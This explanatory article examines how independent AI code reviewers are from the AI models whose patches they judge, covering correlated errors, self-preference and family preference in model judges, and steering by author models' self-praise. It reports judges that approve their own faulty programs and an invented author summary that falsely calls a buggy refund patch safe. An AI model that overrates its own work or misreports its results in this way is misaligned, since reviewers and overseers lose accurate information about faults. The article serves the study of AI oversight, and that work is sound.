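# Independence of AI code reviewers: different model families, hidden provenance and removed self-praise

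## What an AI reviewer does and what independence means

In AI code review, an AI model, called the reviewer, judges a change to a computer program, usually before the change becomes part of that program. The reviewer may list defects, give a score, or approve or reject the change. Increasingly, another AI model, called the author model, writes the change. A review is independent to the extent that the author model's errors, habits and statements do not influence the verdict. Independence differs from skill, because a reviewer can be fully independent yet poor at judging code, and being skilled does not prevent it from sharing all of the author model's blind spots.

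AI has quickly taken on more of both the writing and the reviewing of code. On GitHub, the largest code host, AI agents started over 40% of pull requests (formal proposals to merge a change) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. GitHub's own AI reviewer already accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site early in the year, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that 80% of some 700 software companies used AI review tools by March 2026, but that AI agents left only 23.3% of the review comments, as reported in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

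*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share that the firm labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, no person reviewed nearly a third of the pull requests, so any review they got came from software.

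### From a task to a patch

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model reads a task, often a bug report or a request in a project's issue tracker, and issues a command, such as a search for a file. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model issues the next command. Over dozens of steps, the agent reads the relevant files, edits them and runs tests. The record of these steps is its trajectory. The product is a patch, a proposed change to the code base, which developers usually read as a diff that shows the lines added and removed. The agent then opens a pull request with a description, and may revise the patch in response to a reviewer's comments.

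Take an online shop whose refunds sometimes fail because the payment provider, the outside company that moves the money, answers too late. The task reads: "Try a timed-out refund up to three times in all. Never pay the same refund twice." The author model submits this patch:

```diff
 def refund(payment, amount):
-    key = new_key()
-    return provider.refund(payment.id, amount, key)
+    for attempt in range(3):
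+        key = new_key()
+        try:
+            return provider.refund(payment.id, amount, key)
+        except Timeout:
+            continue
+    raise RefundFailed(payment.id)
```

The provider processes each key only once, so two requests with the same key lead to one payment. But the patch creates the key inside the loop, so every attempt gets a new one. If the provider pays the first time but its response is lost, the second attempt looks like a new refund and the customer receives the money twice. Moving that line above the loop would fix the bug. The author model also wrote a test in which a fake provider times out once *without* paying and then pays. The code passes because the test rests on the same wrong assumption as the code.

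### The review package

Everything that enters the reviewer's input for one review is the review package. For the refund patch it could contain all of the following.

| Item | Content for the refund patch |
|---|---|
| Task text | The two sentences about three attempts and no double payment |
| Diff | The lines above |
| Surrounding code | The provider module, with its rule that a key works once; the functions that call `refund` |
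| Tests | The existing tests, the author model's new one, and their results |
| Pull request description | "Makes refunds robust against timeouts" |
| Commit trailers | Lines at the foot of the commit message, such as a "Co-authored-by" with the agent's name |
| Model name | The author model's name, in the account or in the reviewer's instructions |
| The author's reasoning | "A timeout means the payment did not go through, so a retry is harmless" |
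| Closing summary | "All tests pass. Refunds are now safe to retry." |

A reviewer needs the diff and one fact from the surrounding code to find the double refund, and the task text to establish that it is a defect rather than a design choice. The trailers and the model name are provenance, meaning information on who or what produced the patch, and have no bearing on whether customers are refunded twice. The closing summary is self-praise, meaning statements by the author model that its work is correct, complete, tested or safe. Its first sentence is true and its second is false, and this mixture makes such summaries hard to handle. The reasoning is even more ambiguous because it states the wrong assumption plainly, which could help a reviewer find the bug or cause them to miss it.

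Self-praise often reaches a reviewer as part of the normal workflow. GitHub's coding agent checks its own changes for security and quality problems, attempts fixes, and reports what it did in the pull request summary, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*. A reviewer that starts with the summary reads the agent's account of its work before seeing the code.

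### Judging a patch before merging

The simplest way to get an AI review is to paste a diff into a prompt and ask a model to find bugs. In *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), engineers at the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare report that this produced vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. They replaced it with a system that launches up to seven specialised reviewers for areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each reviewer runs in its own session and can search the code base. A coordinating model then removes duplicate findings, assesses how serious each one is, and posts a single comment. The coordinator can also approve the change or block the merge.

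A few standard measures describe how well such a reviewer does. Suppose the refund patch has four real defects: the double refund, the missing pause between attempts, the missing log entry for each timeout, and a new error, `RefundFailed`, that the calling code does not handle. The reviewer posts five comments. Three correctly identify the missing pause, the missing log entry and the unhandled error. The other two are false alarms, comments on defects that do not exist. In one, the reviewer claims that `range(3)` makes four attempts, but it makes three. In the other, it claims that nothing checks for negative amounts, but the calling code does.

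- *Precision* is the share of comments that are right: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- *Recall* is the share of real defects that the reviewer finds: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. It is low if either one is low.
- An *escaped defect* is one that the review passes. Here it is the double refund.

All of these figures weight every defect equally, so a reviewer can have a respectable F1 and still miss the only bug that costs money. When a reviewer gives one verdict per patch instead of a list of defects, the same terms apply to patches. Recall is then the share of faulty patches that the reviewer rejects, and a false alarm is a sound patch that it rejects.

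Precision is easier to observe than recall, because developers react to comments. Lin (2026) and three co-authors collected 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and the developers' replies from 239 GitHub repositories. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. The acceptance rate does not equal precision, because some rejected comments were redundant or out of scope rather than false. The replies also can't be used to measure recall, because developers can't reply to comments the reviewer failed to make.

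### Judging a patch as a source of reward

The other use of a reviewer is to produce better author models. Researchers usually call this kind of reviewer a verifier, which *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) defines as a procedure that scores a candidate patch for a given issue. The score can be used to pick the best of several attempts, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the author model writes many patches and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some verifiers run the code, mostly through tests. Others only read it, which takes fewer resources and gives finer scores, but they can respond to style and other surface cues instead of correctness.

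When a reviewer gives scores instead of verdicts, its performance is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) showed why this matters for training. Its verifier reads the author model's whole trajectory and answers YES (the issue is solved) or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the summed probabilities of YES and NO, so 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO gives 0.75. An early experiment compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%. One had an AUROC 0.095 higher and was three times better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the real frequency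 of success. Reinforcement learning with that verifier improved the author model smoothly, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed. Picking the best attempt only requires the top score to be right, but training also uses the scores of all the failures and near misses.

A reviewer's errors therefore do more harm in this role, because rewarding the misplaced key during training makes the author model more likely to write it again, while missing it before a merge lets through one double refund. SWE-RM is also closely related to the models it scored, since Shum and colleagues built it on a Qwen3 model and used it to score work by Qwen3-Coder models. But they took its training labels from test results, so a failing patch counted as a negative example even if it came with a confident summary. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) instead presents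 a verifier that judges patches from any agent without using the trajectory, reference tests or developer's solution.

### Independence before AI

The demand for a separate checker long predates language models. In safety-critical software, the practice is called independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification checks that software matches its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose. The engineers' association IEEE (1986) approved a standard for planning both, IEEE 1012, which the US government adopted for federal use. The current edition, IEEE (2025), also covers hardware and whole systems. NASA's *SWE-141* requires IV&V for human spaceflight and for projects that cost more than $1 billion, among others, because developers may have conflicts of interest or unintentional biases about their own work. Even skilled developers need independent checks. NASA's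 best engineers had worked on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, yet NASA still found problems well into operations, once people brought new tools and perspectives to the software.

*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies report by a committee that examined the Shuttle's software, divides this independence into three parts. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their understanding "without influence from the development team", and use their own tools. Managerial independence means that they work in a separate organisation and decide what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that the developers do not control their budget.

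Using a different model provides some technical independence but no managerial or financial independence. A model from another developer took no part in writing the refund patch, but the closing summary can still influence its understanding if the review package includes it. The committee also warned that tools common to both sides can mask errors, and two models that learned from the same public code are close to being a common tool. Managerial and financial independence depend on who picks the reviewer, writes its instructions, can overrule a rejection and pays for the run. If the team that operates the author model does all of this, the arrangement resembles what the committee called embedded IV&V, in which the checkers report to the developers' own management and share the developers' checklists. The committee thought that form was barely independent. But the US Air Force had found that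 the farther the checkers were from the development team, the later their findings arrived.

### How a reviewer can depend on the author

When the author and reviewer are both language models, technical independence can fail through shared mistakes, favouritism or steering. These problems need different safeguards.

Shared mistakes are the clearest case. If training left both models with the same poor understanding of lost replies, the reviewer approves the misplaced key for the same reason the author model wrote it. This is an example of error correlation, which means that two models go wrong on the same items more often than expected from their separate error rates. Removing material from the review package does not help, because the fault is in the reviewer. The safeguard is to use a reviewer from a different model family. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share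 a base model, training data or training methods. A test in which the provider pays but the reply is lost would also expose the bug, whichever model reviews the code.

Favouritism affects how a reviewer rates code, not whether it can see the bug. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above its real quality, and family preference is the same tendency towards the output of related models. Suppose two refund patches contain the same bug, but one is in the reviewer's own style and the other is in a stranger's. A reviewer with a blind spot for that bug passes both, while a reviewer with a self-preference rates the first more leniently. Using a reviewer from a different model family is a safeguard against both problems. Hiding provenance helps to the extent that the preference depends on a name or a commit trailer, but the diff still shows the code's style.

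Steering comes from the conversation around the code. One source is what the author model claims about its work, which is why its self-praise should be removed from the package. The other is the session's history, which can lead to self-attribution bias. A model with this bias rates the same content more leniently when the conversation makes it look like the model's own earlier output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) isolates the effect by having a model rate patches for correctness from 1 to 10. In the neutral version, the user proposes the patch. In another, the model writes the patch and rates it in the same turn. In a third, the experimenters insert the patch into the conversation as though the model had produced it a turn earlier, then ask for the rating. A fresh session, which has none of the history in which the code was written, removes the cue that the code is the reviewer's own.

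No one of these safeguards replaces the others. A reviewer from a different model family that reads "Refunds are now safe to retry" can still be steered by that claim. If the author model reviews the change in a fresh session with only the task, the diff and the code, it won't see the claim, but it may still miss its own mistake of putting the key inside the loop.

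## Why a related reviewer misses the same bugs

A reviewer that shares the author model's misconception about timeouts will approve the refund patch even if it doesn't favour that model's work. The damage from such shared mistakes depends on how often the two models hold the same wrong belief about the same task.

### The joint failure rate

Suppose that every task contains one trap, like the lost reply in the refund task. The author model falls into the trap on a share p of the tasks. The reviewer, given code with that bug in it, overlooks the bug on a share q. A defect escapes when both happen on the same task:

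P(both wrong) = pq + r·√(p(1−p)·q(1−q))

Here r is the error correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient between two lists, one per model, with a 1 for each task the model gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right. The product pq is the escape rate for two models whose errors are independent. The rest of the formula is the increase in that rate from both models going wrong on the same tasks more often than chance.

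With hypothetical error rates of p = 0.10 for the author model and q = 0.20 for the reviewer, the product is 0.02 and the square root is √(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.12. At r = 0, 2% of patches pass review with a defect. At r = 0.2, this rises to 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.044, or 4.4%. The author model still errs on 10% of tasks and the reviewer would still overlook 20% of the bugs across all tasks, but on the patches that are actually faulty, the reviewer now misses 44% instead of 20%. With these error rates, r cannot exceed about 0.67, at which point every faulty patch gets through.

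A miss rate from a public benchmark can therefore be too low. If people or unrelated models wrote the benchmark's bugs, the rate is something like q, but a team needs the miss rate on bugs written by its own author model.

### Programs written separately still fail together

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority result. The Airbus A310 used a two-program form of this method to control its slats and flaps. The main argument for the method was that if two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one input in a million, provided their failures are independent.

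In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 output values with those of a heavily tested reference program and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

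Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected count (z = 100.51), and a z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

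The shared bugs were mostly misconceptions, while slips such as a wrong array index caused failures in only one program at a time. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Others overlooked that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared bug turned up at both universities, so a common teacher was not the cause. The misplaced refund key is also a misconception, because a competent programmer who misunderstands timeouts would write it.

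The result angered some supporters of the method. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students argued that the student programmers in the experiment had followed a "casual programming process" with too little testing, and that UCLA's own experiments had found hardly any identical faults. Almost five years later, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the UCLA experiments had tested independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test it, they argued, because bugs that look unrelated can still cause failures on the same input. By then, a NASA-led study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on its team, had also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson had claimed less than their critics supposed.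 Their claim covered one small application, and they said the gain from voting is smaller than the theory predicts, which still leaves room for some gain. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still called fault correlation a debatable topic.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The study combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Over half of these never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle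 that runs through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that holds them. In each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. The total over all languages was only 429, so these must have been nearly the same inputs each time.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. So a second opinion is worth having even when errors are correlated, though it helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

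*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems rather than a single specification. If one solution fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance. On average, about 66% of the pairs of solutions to a problem shared significantly more than that. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the figure rose to about 72%. A majority vote of three solutions achieved only 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when one model had written all three.

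### Models that agree on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it takes only the questions both got wrong and counts how often they picked the same wrong option. It leaves out the other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

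The data came from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

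Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree on wrong answers more often. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture another 7.6. On HELM, where the architecture is often secret, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a larger effect there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

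The same paper also showed that shared errors can distort a judgement even without favouritism. One model acted as the judge, and its answers became the answer key for grading the other models. Any wrong answer a model shared with the judge was therefore marked correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own developer. The grading only compared answer letters, so neither writing style nor a model's name could have influenced it.

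Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a finer measure of similarity, which they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). A plain error correlation treats two models as alike whenever both are wrong, even if one picks B and the other D. CAPA separates these cases, and it also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option:

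- *Observed agreement* is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. For one question this is the sum of p₁(o)·p₂(o) over the options o, and the measure averages it over all questions.
- *Chance agreement* is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach. If they give the correct option probabilities a₁ and a₂ on average, and each question has k options, it is a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(k−1).
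- *CAPA* is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). It is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for complete agreement.

In an invented example, two models each assign a probability of 0.8 to the correct one of four options. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is 0.097/0.347, or about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this held for every judge after controlling for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model was ten points more accurate. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards similar models, but shared mistakes alone could produce the same pattern,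 because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer correct, whichever model wrote it. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations, so self-preference has to be tested separately.

Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even between models from different developers. This may not hold for code. When Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on coding contest problems, the stronger models had failure patterns less like those of other models, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed on the same tests. Most of the twelve were small or old by the time of publication, so it is unclear whether the result applies to the models that now write most code.

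### How many judges a panel is worth

If one reviewer shares the author model's blind spots, a team may add more reviewers. The benefit again depends on r. When n independent judges vote, the random error in their average vote shrinks in proportion to n, measured as variance. When their errors have an average correlation r, the variance is 1+(n−1)r times larger than that, so the panel carries as much information as this many independent judges:

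effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

This equals n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. It never exceeds 1/r, however many judges a team adds, so a panel with r = 0.2 can never be worth more than five independent judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured r for ten judges: five small open-weight models, each with two prompts. The judges chose the better of two responses on 1,133 items with trusted labels. The mean correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. This number describes the information lost to correlation and does not predict the majority's accuracy.

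Stronger judges' errors overlapped more. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In the test closest to code review, Hossain and colleagues also had six frontier models judge code. The majority was right on 80% of items, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.33, making the six equivalent to about 2.3 independent judges. This estimate is rough because the majority was wrong on only 12 items.

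*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) reported an even smaller number, finding that nine judges from seven model families were worth only 2.18 independent judges. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The mean correlation between judges was 0.39, and the best single judge did about as well as all nine together. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

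### What a change of family can and cannot do

The measurements suggest that using a reviewer from another developer reduces the problem but doesn't reliably solve it, so shared training is probably not the whole cause. In the table, "related" means the same model, agent tool or developer, depending on the source. For Hugging Face, it also includes a shared base architecture. Kim and colleagues' figures are estimates for models of average accuracy.

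| Source | Task | Measure | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | Writing code: one program | Pairs that fail on exactly the same inputs, among pairs where both fail | 65% | 55% |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Writing code: contest problems | Share of the possible gain that a vote of three captures | 27% | 44% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Multiple choice | Same wrong answer | 54% | 40% |
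| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Multiple choice | Same wrong answer | 62% | 60% |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | Choosing the better response | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Relatedness matters in most rows, but unrelated models are still far from independent in every row. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60). Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

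The two rows about code concern models that *write* programs. A reviewer sees the finished code and may notice a mistake it would have made itself, so these figures may not apply to review. Kohli names code review as a task where the correlation could differ. There are few direct tests of cross-family review on real patches, and a later section covers them.

Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges and small open-weight judges made nearly uncorrelated errors (r = 0.07) when choosing the better of two responses, but the small judges were right only 66% of the time. Suppose that these figures held for code and that a frontier author model errs on 10% of tasks. A frontier reviewer with an error rate of q = 0.08 and an error correlation with the author of r = 0.56 would approve faulty patches on 5.4% of tasks. A small reviewer with q = 0.34 and r = 0.07 would do so on 4.4%, though it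 would probably also reject many sound patches. These figures come from a different task and are only an illustration, but they show why a team should consider both a reviewer's accuracy and how much it differs from the author model.

### Measuring the correlation on a team's own bugs

Published correlations vary too much between tasks for a team to rely on one. The team can instead measure the correlation, r, for its own pair of models using a set of known bugs. The bugs can be historical, taken from the project's records along with their fixes, or seeded, which means inserted on purpose. Each bug needs a test that exposes it.

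1. The author model solves each task afresh, and the test shows whether it makes the known mistake.
2. The reviewer gets a version of the code that contains the bug, with no hint that there is one, and either reports it or misses it.
3. The team counts the tasks on which the author model erred, those on which the reviewer missed the bug, and those on which both happened.

Suppose the author model errs on 20 of 200 tasks and the reviewer errs on 40. By chance alone, both would err on 20 × 40/200 = 4 of the same tasks on average, and rarely on more than seven. If they both err on 9, the joint rate is 0.045, and the formula for joint failure gives r = (0.045 − 0.02)/0.12, or about 0.21.

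Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 labelled items, and Kohli's estimate settled at about 200. The number of errors the models make matters more than the number of items, so strong models need to be tested on bugs hard enough that they miss some. Using old bugs from public projects is also risky because both models may have seen the fixes in training.

Some bugs are hard for almost everyone to spot, which raises r for any pair of models. The team can measure what relatedness adds by running several reviewers on the same bugs, including one from the author model's family, and comparing their values of r. If r is no lower for a reviewer from another family than for the related one, switching families has added little independence, and a test or a human reader has to catch the bugs that both models miss.

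The team should also read those bugs individually, because an average can hide a cluster of shared failures. When Hossain and colleagues altered the labels so that one group of judges failed together, the correlation among all the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority's verdicts got worse. Two models could likewise have a low r overall and still both miss bugs involving lost replies.

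## Whether models favour their own and related models' work

An AI reviewer that can spot a bug may still approve the code because it overrates code like its own. The usual evidence for this self-preference is that a model acting as judge scores its own output above other models' output. That difference alone doesn't prove bias, because the judge's output may be better.

Suppose reviewers A and B each judge 100 of their own patches and 100 from an unrelated model. Each approves 75 of its own and 60 of the unrelated model's, a raw gap of 15 percentage points. Tests then show how many of the patches work.

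| | A: own patches | A: other model's | B: own patches | B: other model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 75 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Correct according to tests | 70 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| Approvals in excess | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

Reviewer A is five points too generous to every model, including itself, so correcting for quality removes its gap. Reviewer B is five points too generous to the other model and 15 points too generous to itself, so ten points of its gap remain after the correction. Those ten points may still not be favouritism, because B's faulty patches could be harder to judge than the other model's.

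### Correcting for quality without tests

Most writing has no tests, so researchers need a substitute for its true quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, combined the verdicts of three strong models from other families into a "gold judgement". Their DBG score is the share of comparisons a judge awards to its own answers, minus the share the gold judgement awards to them. In their model of the process, it equals the average over all prompts of

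σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where δ is the true quality gap between the two answers, b is the undeserved bonus the judge gives itself, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap into a probability of winning.

One of their tests compared Qwen2.5-72B with Llama-3.1-70B on general instructions. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time, so Qwen seemed to favour itself by 2.3 percentage points. But the gold judgement preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama had overrated itself by 4.5.

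The gold judgement is only a substitute, and it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled comparisons. The DBG score also depends on the opponent, so scores from different pairings are hard to compare. A bonus of b = 0.4 adds about 10 points when the two answers are equally good (δ = 0) but only 1.5 points when the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3), because that answer would have won nearly every time anyway.

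Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead, and had each judge score one answer at a time. They fitted a regression that, leaving out a term for the quality being rated, has this form:

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ × (own answer) + λ × (relative's answer)

Each term in brackets is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. In their illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If humans rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

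Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from other models in their family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers more on logical correctness, the quality closest to what a code reviewer assesses.

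This method also has a limitation, because it counts any preference that the judge has and the human raters lack as self-preference. For example, a judge that favours bullet points and writes many of them would seem to favour its own work. Spiliopoulou and colleagues ruled out a preference for length, but not every other preference in style.

### When a program can check the answer

Code needs no substitute, because tests show which program works. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were maths problems, general-knowledge questions and MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises with tests. They separated legitimate from harmful self-preference by looking at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

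Much of the preference was legitimate. When the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own program or general-knowledge answer, they were right 81–89% of the time. Models that wrote better code also judged code better (correlation 0.90). But when a large judge's own program failed and the other program passed, the judge still chose its own roughly 50–75% of the time.

On the maths and general-knowledge tasks, stronger models did worse in this last respect. That seems to contradict Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose DBG scores fell from 41.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1% for the 14-billion-parameter one. A formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, shows how both can be true:

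average bias = (1 − a)h − a(1 − l)

Here a is the share of comparisons the judge deserves to win, h is how often it picks its own answer when it deserves to lose, and l is how often it does so when it deserves to win. A strong judge with a = 0.9, h = 0.8 and l = 0.95 has an average bias of 0.08 − 0.045 = 0.035. A weak judge with a = 0.4, h = 0.5 and l = 0.8 has an average bias of 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The strong judge is more likely to pick its own answer when it deserves to lose, but it deserves to lose less often. For code review, h matters more than the average bias, because a reviewer's job is to catch faulty patches.

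Even a high h does not prove favouritism, because a judge that failed a task may not understand it well enough to judge anyone's answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a matched baseline, in which they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the same correct rival. If a judge votes for its own faulty program with 40% probability and for another model's faulty program with 35% probability, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference.

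Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On the Python exercises, seven of the eleven judges still significantly favoured themselves, by 1 to 10 points. Qwen2.5-72B had the largest remaining preference, at 10.3 points, down from a raw rate of 25.8%. The four judges without a significant preference were Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-3B, which had the highest raw rate (50.1%) but a corrected preference of −0.4 points. Each of these estimates is based on only 45 to 147 failed programs.

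The remaining preference could still be a blind spot, because a judge may accept its own wrong program but detect a different mistake in another model's. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar though less precise results. The check is more convincing for maths and multiple choice than for code, where two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

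### How large the preference is on code

In all the tests with checkable answers so far, the judge had to choose between two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) came closer to code review in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, where they showed twelve judges one program at a time. The programs solved 177 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Each of 5,685 hidden tests became a yes-or-no criterion, and the judge decided whether the program met it.

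Their measure is the share of a program's failed tests that the judge wrongly marks as passed. The self-preference ratio is this share for the judge's own programs divided by the average share for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The family ratio uses programs from related models in place of the judge's own. The table shows nine of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Ratio for own code | Ratio for relatives' code |
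|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The self-preference ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges, and the family ratio for eleven, though some of these ratios were barely above 1. So having code judged by another model from the same developer, instead of the model that wrote it, does little to reduce favouritism.

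Ratios exaggerate the bias of accurate judges, so GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks. A judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own has a ratio of 20, while one that wrongly passes 40% and 48% has a ratio of 1.2. Yet the number of extra failures each judge passes when the work is its own is similar, at 9.5 and 8 per hundred.

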